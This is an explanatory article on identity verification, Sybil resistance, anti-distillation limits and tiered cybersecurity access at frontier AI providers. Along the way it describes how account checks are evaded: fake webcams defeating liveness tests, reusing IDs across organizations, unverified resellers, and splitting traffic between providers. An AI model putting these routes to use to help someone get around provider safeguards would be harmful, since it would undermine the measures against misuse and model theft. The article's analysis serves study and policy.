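# Identity checks, trusted-access tiers and resistance to fake accounts for frontier AI APIs

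## Accounts, identities and the problem of many accounts

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), mostly sell access to the models without giving customers a copy. The customer's software sends text over the internet to servers that the provider or a partner controls, and the servers send back an answer. Models sold this way are called *closed models*, and the interface through which software reaches them is an *API* (application programming interface). Because every request passes through those servers, the provider can refuse some customers, limit how much others use, and reserve certain abilities for a few. These controls depend on knowing who the customers are and detecting when two accounts belong to the same customer.

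Banks have dealt with this problem for much longer, using a practice called *know-your-customer*, or KYC. The international standard is Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarises it as requiring a bank to verify who its client is, identify the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the client) and understand what the business relationship is for. AI providers have borrowed the term and some of the practice, though it fits their business only loosely. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern models while people are using them, notes that KYC for AI usually meant checking large, identifiable customers who rent computers for long training runs. An API provider handles large numbers of small requests, many written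 by other programs.

Providers may need to know something about the customer as well as the request, because much of the knowledge in question is *dual-use*, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful work. A thief can use the same skill as a program's owner to find a flaw in the program, so the wording of a request may not settle whether to answer it. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), this problem is common enough in science that suppressing such abilities across the board could hold back medicine, public health and defensive research. One remedy it proposes is to tie access to verified users and purposes.

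### The route of a request

Suppose a small company runs a homework app on a Claude model. An employee opens an account in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers. The account belongs to an *organization*, the unit to which Anthropic assigns limits on spending and on requests per minute. The employee then creates an *API key*, a long secret string, and stores it on the company's server. When a pupil types a question, the app sends it to that server, which forwards it to Anthropic with the key attached. Anthropic's machines look up the organization behind the key, run the model and return the answer to the pupil through the company's server. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, each response carries identifiers for the request and the organization. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes nearly the same arrangement, with a secret key and usage that counts toward an organization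 and a project within it.

Anyone who holds an API key can send requests as the customer. Anthropic's *Authentication* distinguishes keys that act as a particular employee from keys that act as a "service account" for software. It also describes an older type that is tied only to a workspace, a subdivision of the organization, and keeps working after the employee who made it leaves. Customers can give a key an expiry date or restrict it to certain network addresses, which limits what a thief can do with it. But customers decide whether to take these precautions, and a customer who wants to share a key has no reason to.

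On this direct route, the provider has the account details, the means of payment, the network address the request came from, the key, the time and the text itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions network addresses, request metadata and shared payment methods among the clues that connected fraudulent accounts to one another and to their operators. But in the homework example, the address is that of the company's server and the card is also the company's, so the text is the only information Anthropic has about the pupil.

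Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, studied how much a provider can infer from the timing of requests alone. The paper notes that "the provider sees keys, never workers", where a worker is a running program that sends requests. Eight workers can take turns on forty keys, and one key can serve a thousand pupils. The log records which key each request used, when it arrived and when the answer finished, so the provider can only infer how many people or programs are behind the requests.

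Providers have a partial remedy for abuse by their customers' own users. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers who serve end users attach a *safety identifier* to every request. This is a stable label for each end user, which the customer can create by scrambling the user's email address so that OpenAI never learns it. When OpenAI is confident of a serious violation, it can block that label without blocking the customer's other users. Because the customer creates the label, it proves nothing about the person, so OpenAI asks customers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts. This leaves the customer to recognise returning offenders, which it may be no better equipped than OpenAI to do, or may not want to do.

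The chain can also include an *authorised reseller*, which sells access with the provider's permission, or a gateway service, which occupies much the same position. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs such a gateway. The customer's program sends its request to Vercel's address with a key for Vercel's service, and can add a safety identifier for its own end user. What the model's maker can learn about that end user then depends on both the customer and Vercel passing information along.

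Cloud platforms are the largest intermediaries, and what a model's maker can see on them depends on who runs the service. Anthropic itself runs some of Claude's cloud offerings, including the one on Microsoft Foundry. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs Amazon Bedrock on its own terms. It keeps its copy of each model in accounts that the model's maker cannot enter, so the maker has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and answers, as AWS's *Data protection* states. AWS does the monitoring instead. For two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS generally stores all traffic for up to 30 days and that its staff may read what its classifiers flag. Certain eligible customers are exempt from storage until the end of 2026.

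None of the stored text goes to Anthropic. In June 2026, AWS told customers that they had to permit sharing with the model's maker before they could use Fable 5. By October, AWS's *Data retention* described that setting as a leftover that no longer causes any sharing. What a model's maker can see of cloud traffic therefore depends on contracts as much as on engineering, and it can change within months. If someone splits traffic between Anthropic's own API and Bedrock, each company has only part of the evidence.

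### Four things that "who is this?" can mean

When OpenAI announced identity checks for its latest models, *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, by the market-research firm Forrester, listed likely motives, including keeping out developers from certain countries, tying each developer to a single organization, enforcing rate limits, preventing model theft, and connecting dangerous prompts to real names. No single check can achieve all of these aims, because they depend on at least four different facts: whether a real person stands behind the account (*personhood*), whether it is that person's only account (*uniqueness*), whether the customer's country, owner or profession is permitted (*eligibility*), and whether the customer will act as they said they would (*use*).

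An identity document and a selfie are good at establishing that an account holder is a real person. Both OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* ask for a physical government ID and, in some cases, a photograph of the holder's face. Organizations go through a separate business check on names, addresses and registration numbers. Yet a real person can have several accounts. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a user who, eight months later, carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who come back, but O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company discovered the same person had used a second account only after the perpetrator's name became public.

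OpenAI's verification rules address uniqueness by allowing an individual to verify only one account or organization. A customer who does not pass verification keeps whatever access they already had, so the rule limits only access that requires verification, not the number of ordinary accounts.

A provider can also check that each account belongs to a different person without learning anything else about its users. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a digital credential that an issuer gives to each person at most once, and that lets the holder sign up to a service under a pseudonym. The service can then admit each holder once and keep out those it has banned, without knowing their names. It would not learn whether a holder is eligible for the service. For example, a student in Shanghai and a student in Chicago could hold equally good credentials, but Anthropic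 does not sell commercial access to Claude in China.

Eligibility is also hard to check because it often depends on who owns the customer, not on who uses the account. Anthropic's exclusion, for example, also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. If a firm in Singapore has one account and a director with a genuine passport, whether Anthropic may serve it still depends on who owns its shares, which the passport doesn't show.

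Even an eligible customer, such as a working microbiologist at a university with proper oversight, may lend the login to a friend or have plans that the university knows nothing about. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how well models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends access for verified scientists. It also lists obstacles, including credential sharing and "the difficulty of verifying intent, not just identity".

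Providers cannot rely only on watching what customers do, because good behaviour does not show that a customer is eligible. Someone in an excluded country who debugs a shop's website through an unauthorised reseller is doing nothing harmful, but the provider has still barred them. Behaviour is also often hard to interpret. Khilar's tests included a legitimate company that spread one queue of jobs over ten of its own keys. The company was included because this pattern looks exactly like that of a campaign using fake accounts. Timing could show that the keys shared machinery, but not why.

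### The lone misuser and the harvester

How much each of these facts matters depends on what the provider is trying to prevent. Two adversaries with very different needs come up often.

The *lone misuser* needs a few answers, such as a missing step in a laboratory procedure or a working attack on one piece of software. "Lone" refers to the small number of accounts and requests involved, and the misuser need not be an amateur. Anthropic (2026) found suspected state-sponsored groups, profit-seeking criminals and politically motivated individuals behind cyber operations it had disrupted over six months. Any of them could be lone misusers if a few answers are enough for their purpose. A provider can refuse the request, reserve the answer for customers it has vetted, or ban the account afterwards. A ban works only as long as the misuser cannot get another account, and they need only one. According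 to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator kept talking to ChatGPT from a second account after OpenAI had closed the first.

The *harvester* needs answers in bulk, usually for *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but it becomes a dispute when a competitor does it without permission. No single answer matters much to the harvester. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes a distillation query as "indistinguishable from a legitimate one" from the API's side. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

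The line between the two is not sharp. Someone harvesting answers to copy one narrow skill may not need millions of them. Khilar cites an experiment in which 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, which one busy account could collect, raised a very small model's score on a school mathematics test by up to ten percentage points. The number of accounts matters because copying a frontier model's broad abilities takes far more answers.

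The obvious defence is to limit how much each customer can request. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) lists usage quotas, rate limits and the attacker's budget among the factors that restrict the number of queries. Both OpenAI and Anthropic apply limits, and Anthropic sets them for the whole organization, so a customer cannot get a higher limit by creating more API keys. Such limits do not stop a lone misuser who needs only twenty requests, because any cap that leaves the service useful to honest customers will allow that many.

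A per-account limit restrains a harvester only to the extent that accounts are scarce. If each account may send *L* requests a day and the harvester wants *Q* answers within *T* days, it needs *Q* / (*L* × *T*) accounts. Under a cap of 1,000 requests a day, collecting ten million answers in thirty days takes 334 accounts. Halving the cap raises that number to 667 and inconveniences every heavy user. The lower cap is a real barrier if the extra 333 accounts are hard to get, but otherwise the harvester still collects all ten million answers.

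In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many independent users to get around per-user limits. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. The standard account, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed that in networks of cooperating computers with no central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A company selling a closed model is better placed because it can act as that authority for its own customers or rely on someone else's certificates. Its *Sybil resistance* is the degree to which it makes extra identities expensive, hard to get or useless to a single party.

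## How providers check a person or an organization

A provider certifies its own customers mostly by relying on existing government records. OpenAI and Anthropic both check individuals (*identity verification*) and organizations (*business verification*). Anthropic hires Persona Identities, a San Francisco company, to carry out the checks.

### Checking a person

Neither company asks every customer for an ID. OpenAI may ask for one when a customer wants certain products, features or models. It may also ask any user for an ID to confirm eligibility for its services, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that since January 2026 OpenAI has estimated whether a ChatGPT user is a minor from signals such as the account's age and active hours. A user classified as a minor can lift the resulting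 restrictions with a live selfie, an ID or both, depending on the region.

The customer then photographs the document. Both companies refuse scans, screenshots and digital driver's licences. Unlike a screenshot, a photograph of a plastic card can show its edges and how its hologram catches the light. OpenAI accepts only documents from countries and territories it supports. But it takes residence permits and employment cards as well as passports, so a foreigner may be able to use a document from the country where they live.

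Neither company describes on its help page how it tests the document, but the usual methods are well known. Software identifies the type of document, compares the layout and typefaces with a template for that type, and looks for signs of editing. It also checks that the different parts of the document agree. For example, the machine-readable lines on a passport's photo page contain check digits. To calculate one, the software multiplies the characters of a field by 7, 3 and 1 in rotation, adds the results and keeps the last digit of the sum. A birth date of 12 August 1974 appears as 740812, which gives 49 + 12 + 0 + 56 + 3 + 2 = 122, so the check digit must be 2. This catches a forger who changes the date but forgets the digit, but anyone who knows the rule can calculate the right one.

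Many passports also contain a chip with data that the issuing state has signed digitally. A forger cannot produce that signature without the state's secret key. A phone needs a short-range radio to read the chip, but OpenAI and Anthropic list only a camera in their requirements, so their checks probably depend on the photograph.

A stolen passport could pass all of these tests, so a provider may also ask for a live selfie. A *liveness test* tries to confirm that the camera is pointing at a living person, not a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. The ChatGPT prompt that 新智元 described in June 2026 asked the user to turn their head and blink on video. A cheat can bypass the camera with software that imitates a webcam and plays a prepared video. In April 2026 Anthropic let customers use either a phone or a computer's webcam, but it now asks for a phone. It gives no reason for the change,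 but a fake camera is generally easier to install on a computer than on a phone.

The next step is the face match. Software turns the portrait on the ID and the selfie into lists of numbers, called templates, and calculates how similar they are. If the similarity score is above a threshold, the software counts the faces as a match. A higher threshold rejects more genuine holders, such as people whose passport photograph is nine years old, and a lower one accepts more lookalikes.

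The check described so far compares one face with one document. To limit how many accounts a person can verify, the provider must also search its earlier checks for the same person, which is harder. A search by document number misses someone who used a passport the first time and a driver's licence the second. A search by name and birth date can confuse two people who share both. Searching by face avoids these problems, but false matches become more common as the database grows. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, it would be very good for comparing a selfie with one passport, but a search through five million stored faces would produce an average of five false matches for every new applicant. A provider would need other evidence before refusing someone because of such a match. OpenAI has such a limit but does not describe on its help page how it finds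 repeat applicants.

The provider then decides whether to grant access, and its decision can differ from the result of the document check. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had refused them access without an explanation or a second attempt, even though an outside firm had confirmed their ID. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's published rules, which list an organization's failure to meet "current eligibility requirements" among the common reasons for refusal.

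Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. In October 2026, holders of Russian passports in New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia reported losing their Claude accounts after submitting their documents. Tech Times' *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality alone was the cause. One user shared an unauthenticated message in which Anthropic attributed the ban to "a large number of signals associated with your account". A check may therefore prompt a decision based partly on the account's history.

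Anthropic gives customers several attempts to pass an identity check, then offers a help form to those who still fail. Customers whose accounts it has banned can file a separate appeal. OpenAI tells customers who fail that nobody can manually override the result, and that the notice they received will explain any retry or appeal options.

### Checking an organization

Business verification starts with information the applicant provides about the company. OpenAI asks for the legal name exactly as it appears in official records, an address, contact information and a description of what the organization does or wants to use OpenAI for. It may also ask for a tax or registration number and official documents. Anthropic asks for the name, address and registration number.

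The provider can then look the organization up. OpenAI may compare the submission with business registers or tax records, which would catch an invented company or a wrong number. How much more it learns depends on the register. The British register lists directors and, for most companies, the people with significant control. The public search in Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, shows that a company exists and who receives its legal mail, but not who owns it. A company formed last week can also pass a register check, because its entry is genuine.

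Registration details are often public, so anyone could copy those of a well-known firm into an application. The provider therefore also has to establish that the applicant has *authority to act* for the organization. It can look for the applicant's name among the registered directors, ask for a signed letter or write to an address at the company's own web domain. OpenAI may ask for information showing this authority. Anthropic asks for a government ID from the person who applies on the organization's behalf, and may also ask for a live selfie. *Business Verification for AI API Access*, a guide from Didit, which sells such checks, describes the question as whether a company is real "and who runs it".

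OpenAI's review may also include "compliance or risk screening". A common form of this is *sanctions screening*, in which software compares the names of the company and the people behind it with government lists of parties it is illegal to do business with. The spelling of names varies, especially between alphabets, so the software has to accept near matches, and a person then has to check whether each match is the sanctioned party or someone with a similar name. Risk screening is broader and can cover factors such as a company's age or whether it shares an address with hundreds of others. OpenAI does not list the factors it uses. After the review, it approves the organization, declines it or asks for more information.

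### OpenAI's requirement since April 2025

OpenAI introduced a status called Verified Organization in April 2025 and said that some future models would require it. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that applicants needed a government ID from a supported country, that each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, and that some organizations would not qualify. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies. Gülen suggested that the company may also have wanted to prevent theft of its technology, since it had investigated a possible leak of data to a group linked to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

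OpenAI called its check organization verification, but it relied on a person's ID. According to a reply in the forum thread *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, verification in 2025 gave access to OpenAI's o3 and o4 models, which reason at length before they answer, and to summaries of that reasoning. The image model gpt-image-1 also required verification. Heavy spending did not exempt customers. In *Gpt-images-1 403*, another thread on the forum, a customer in Tier 5, OpenAI's highest ordinary usage level, posted the error message they received when they were denied access until they verified.

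The 90-day rule was awkward for honest companies, which often keep separate organizations for developing, testing and running their software. One customer described a workaround in *Organization Verification failed after identity verification*. They invited someone who had never verified before and made that person an owner of the organization, and the new owner verified successfully with a Canadian passport. This was reasonable for a company with several employees, but it also means that one party can verify as many organizations as it has people willing to show an ID.

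Each ID also became usable again after 90 days, so an operator who planned ahead could have verified four organizations with one ID in nine months. The harvester in the earlier example, who needed 334 accounts to collect ten million answers in a month, could have verified all the accounts over those nine months with 84 IDs. If OpenAI applied the limit to each document rather than each person, someone with both a passport and a driver's licence could have verified twice as many organizations.

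新智元 still reported the 90-day rule in June 2026. By autumn OpenAI had replaced it with the current limit of one verification per person, and anyone who attempts more may lose access. The same harvester would now need 334 people, or forged or hired identities in their place. OpenAI also separated business verification from identity verification. A product may require either or both, and advertisers currently need only business verification.

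OpenAI describes verification as "one part of access eligibility". Some products and models also need a separate review, a particular project or a large enough budget, and approval for one organization or product does not necessarily carry over to another. Cybersecurity work, for instance, needs its own approval under a programme called Daybreak (OpenAI, *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*).

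### Anthropic's checks since April 2026

Anthropic began checking identities a year later and more selectively. In February 2026 it had listed stronger verification of educational and startup accounts among its responses to distillation. In April it published a help page on identity verification, which covered only individuals and said the checks were being introduced "for a few use cases". According to the page, users might be asked to verify their identity when they wanted certain capabilities, which Anthropic did not specify, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures.

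In June Anthropic announced a new privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026), Anthropic may collect an image of the ID and the details on it, a photo or video of the user's face, a template of the face's geometry, and the result of the check. Many readers thought that all Claude users would soon have to show a passport. TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026) reported a reply from Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who said the change concerned the appeals process and only a "small subset of users". These users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned outright, could use the check to appeal.

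A reader's comparison of the help page, Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, supports part of Shihipar's account, because only the instructions for appealing a ban changed between those dates. But the page kept its much wider list of triggers. TechCrunch also found broader purposes in the policy itself, including creating and administering accounts and investigating fraud. Shihipar may have described how Anthropic was using the checks that month, but the published rules let it do more. Customers cannot easily predict when they will have to show an ID, but neither can someone running fake accounts, which may be useful to Anthropic.

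The July policy covers only the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max). According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes do not apply to the Developer Platform, where customers buy API access, or to its team and enterprise plans. Sometime after June, Anthropic added business verification to the help page, a change that probably matters more to those customers.

Persona collects and holds the images of IDs and faces. Anthropic is the *data controller*, which means it decides how the data may be used and how long to keep it. Anthropic's staff can look at the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but the company says it does not copy or store the images. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson did not immediately tell TechCrunch when the data is deleted.

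The present rules of the two companies differ on several points that matter for someone with many accounts:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications per person | One account or organization | No limit stated |
| ID from the person who applies for a business | Depends on the product | Required |
| Equipment | Any device that can take clear pictures | A phone with a camera |
| After a failed check | Existing access continues; no manual override | More attempts, then a help form |

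Anthropic states no limit on accounts per person, so its identity check serves more to link accounts than to cap their number. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that the check will make "user correlation and activity tracking" easier and more accurate. If two accounts are verified with the same face and Anthropic bans one, it has good reason to examine the other. This works only for accounts that Anthropic has chosen to check.

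Passing a check at Anthropic, as at OpenAI, does not by itself give access to restricted cybersecurity work. Anthropic has a separate application for that, and its *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, limits the approval to a single organization.

### Buying the same model elsewhere

A customer who does not want to show OpenAI an ID may be able to buy the same model from another company. The menu of OpenAI's *Changelog* lists Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud as other routes to its models. Customers who use these routes have accounts with the cloud company, which has its own rules about whom to check. OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person therefore does not stop someone from also opening an account with Amazon. Approval for one OpenAI "access path" does not necessarily activate another.

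Smaller intermediaries such as OpenRouter, a gateway service like Vercel's, create the same difficulty. In June 2026 an anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, wrote that all of OpenAI's GPT-5 models were available on OpenRouter "with no verification at all". Nobody has confirmed this. Under a new rule that starts on 20 November 2026, a service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models needs the company's review and approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that only builds a model into its own features does not need approval. The rule lets OpenAI examine the intermediary, but OpenAI may still know nothing about the intermediary's customers.

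Competition also limits how strict a provider can make its checks if others don't do the same. Forrester thought Anthropic's checks might prompt Google and Microsoft to restrict their services further. It also warned that users might run models on their own machines or move to providers that don't ask for ID.

### What a passed check proves

When the finance director of the homework company passes OpenAI's identity check, OpenAI has good evidence that, at that moment, someone with control of the account held a document that looked genuine and that a live face resembled the portrait on it. If the search for earlier checks worked, OpenAI also knows that the director had not already verified another account. A business verification would show that the company's details matched official records that day and that the director seemed entitled to act for it.

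At eleven o'clock, an engineer at the company creates an API key, and from then on OpenAI sees the key, not the director's face. The engineer could give the key to a friend or sell it, and the director could hand over the whole account. In either case, the ten o'clock verification would still be accurate, but it wouldn't show who is using the model now.

The record can also become outdated, for example when the director leaves or the company changes owners. OpenAI does not state on its verification page whether an organization must verify again in either case, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an expiry date for a passed check. Banks have a stricter duty, because the international standard that requires them to identify a customer also requires them to keep the information up to date and monitor whether transactions fit what they know about that customer.

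## Tiered access for cybersecurity work

Once a provider knows who a customer is, it can apply different rules to that customer. OpenAI and Anthropic do this most fully in cybersecurity, where much of the work is dual-use. SQ Magazine gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code", when the code may be their own or copied from a company they plan to steal from.

A provider with one rule for everybody has to refuse both kinds of user or help both. Better filters help only when the conversation contains some clue to the user's purpose, and a careful attacker leaves those clues out. *Trusted access* gets around this by keeping a strict rule for ordinary accounts and giving a looser one to customers the provider has checked. Each set of rules is called a *tier*.

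### What a tier changes

According to OpenAI, a request can fail because the model declines to help or because a safety system outside the model blocks the request, slows it down or sends it to another model. The outside system usually relies on a *classifier*, a program that sorts requests by how risky they look. Van de Meer (2026) describes in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* how a classifier cut off Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session and the older Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can react to something the user never typed.

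Anthropic sorts risky cyber work into two categories. It blocks *prohibited uses*, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, for everyone. By default it also blocks *high-risk dual use*, such as exploiting a flaw during an authorised test, but approved customers can do some or all of this work. OpenAI similarly relaxes the safeguards on its general models for approved customers, and also offers them separate models that refuse less.

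*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports how Anthropic tested the effect of its tiers on Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of 50 tasks. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. In the lowest approved tier they blocked 46 tasks. In the next tier they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. For work like this, approval for the second approved tier removes the whole barrier, so Anthropic depends on having chosen the right customers and on noticing misuse afterwards.

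### OpenAI's programme, from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI announced its programme on 5 February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on its own for hours or days. Individuals could verify their identity on a ChatGPT page. Companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative, and a smaller group of researchers could join by invitation to do riskier work.

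In April OpenAI added access tiers and a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work. It could also reverse engineer binaries, that is, work out what a finished program does without seeing its source code. Defenders do this to understand malware, but the same skill can reveal flaws in commercial software.

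OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the programme, though it at first limited the new model to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 companies that had signed up, mostly large banks and technology or security firms. OpenAI had also given GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testing institutes in the United States and Britain.

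By June, OpenAI's help page listed three levels of access. Anyone could use the ordinary GPT-5.5 for secure coding and patching. Verified defenders could use the same model with more precise safeguards to analyse malware and confirm vulnerabilities. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised offensive testing, including writing *exploits* (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reported that OpenAI still blocked approved users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking systems without authorisation.

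OpenAI introduced the current names, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue is for defensive work, and Red adds offensive testing. The launch loosened OpenAI's rules for some customers days after the company had delayed a stronger model, Astra, for everyone. Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also noted that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

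Companies, governments and individual adults can apply for Blue. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key. Daybreak is not available in every region. Only organizations can apply for Red, although OpenAI says it has made exceptions for some individuals. A company's application must come from one of its administrators. OpenAI may ask about the applicant's cybersecurity capabilities and planned work. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A real person with an honest purpose could fail on that last factor if their work has little influence on the wider field.

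A tier's permissions also depend on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Blue customers face the same safeguards as the public on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Red reduces refusals on the newer models too. It also includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval, and approved organizations can use it through the API only from approved network addresses. A defender who qualified in the summer may therefore have to qualify for a higher tier to get fewer refusals on the latest models.

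Even after approval, the looser rules stay off until an administrator enables them for particular staff or projects. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak, pass requests through it for others or build it into a product. Customers may use it only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Security companies that want to serve clients have to join a separate partner programme, which allows approved firms to build Blue or Red into their products and services.

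### Anthropic's chosen partners

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely.

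Anthropic started with roughly 50 partners and added about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries. Many of the new partners work in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received the model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people.

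Thousands of fake accounts would not help an attacker get onto a list like this, because nobody can join by passing a check and a fake company does not maintain software that 100 million people depend on. An attacker would have to get in through a real partner, for example by stealing a login or recruiting an employee. But the list also excludes almost every honest defender. Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

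On 9 June Anthropic offered the public Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, which sent risky cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Three days later the White House ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and the company disabled both for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among security teams. Mythos 5 was back in use by August, but the episode showed that a vetted customer could lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

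Anthropic then tried to let more defenders benefit from Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can give a model their own instructions. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, can have Mythos 5 search their code, but they receive only a list of flaws and suggested fixes and cannot ask it for an exploit. This is safer than open-ended access, but a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the product still depends on customers scanning only their own code.

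### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's other route, the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), has taken applications since April. It was free and had one tier, which reduced the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models but gave no access to Mythos. On 6 October Anthropic merged it with Glasswing into a programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) cites the dual-use problem as the reason, and states that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work".

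*Defense Access* covers incident response, malware analysis and vulnerability confirmation. It is open to organizations and individuals, such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Applicants complete the usual identity or business check and describe their work. Organizations must also state that they have certain security controls, including multi-factor login. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

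*Red Team Access* adds penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. Only organizations can apply, and at most 75 people in each can use it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the required evidence. A security firm can show, for example, a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in its own name in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

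These requirements are much harder to meet in bulk than an ID check. As the previous section explained, a company formed last week can pass a search of the business register. To qualify for Red Team Access as a small testing firm, it would have to wait a year and produce two certified testers and evidence of a client. A well-funded group might do this for a single account, but a harvester could hardly do it for each of the hundreds of accounts it needs.

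*Specialized Access* has the fewest safeguards and allows at most 25 users per organization. It is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfer infrastructure. Applicants must show that they are authorized to run these tests and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application "in depth in collaboration with the US government", but its help page names no agency and does not explain whether the government can veto an applicant. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that Glasswing members will move into this tier without needing new approval for the current models.

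Enrolled customers must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, unless their organization already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits large-scale destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The tiers do not change its biology safeguards.

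An earlier October version of the help page said Anthropic might refuse an organization that failed verification, did work that was not mainly defensive, or operated where a government could force it to hand over access. Anthropic also takes "a more cautious approach" to companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Documents about the applicant cannot settle some of these concerns, because they involve what could happen to the access later.

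The two programmes now have a similar structure:

| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic CVP |
|---|---|---|
| Without approval | Secure coding, code review, patching | Code review, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts |
| Defensive tier | Blue: individuals, companies and governments | Defense: individuals and organizations |
| Offensive testing | Red: organizations, with rare exceptions | Red Team: organizations, up to 75 users each |
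| Most restricted level | GPT-6 Cyber: Red organizations with a further approval | Specialized: up to 25 users each, reviewed with the US government |
| Strongest general models | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 only with Red | Mythos 5.2 in every tier, with safeguards that depend on the tier |
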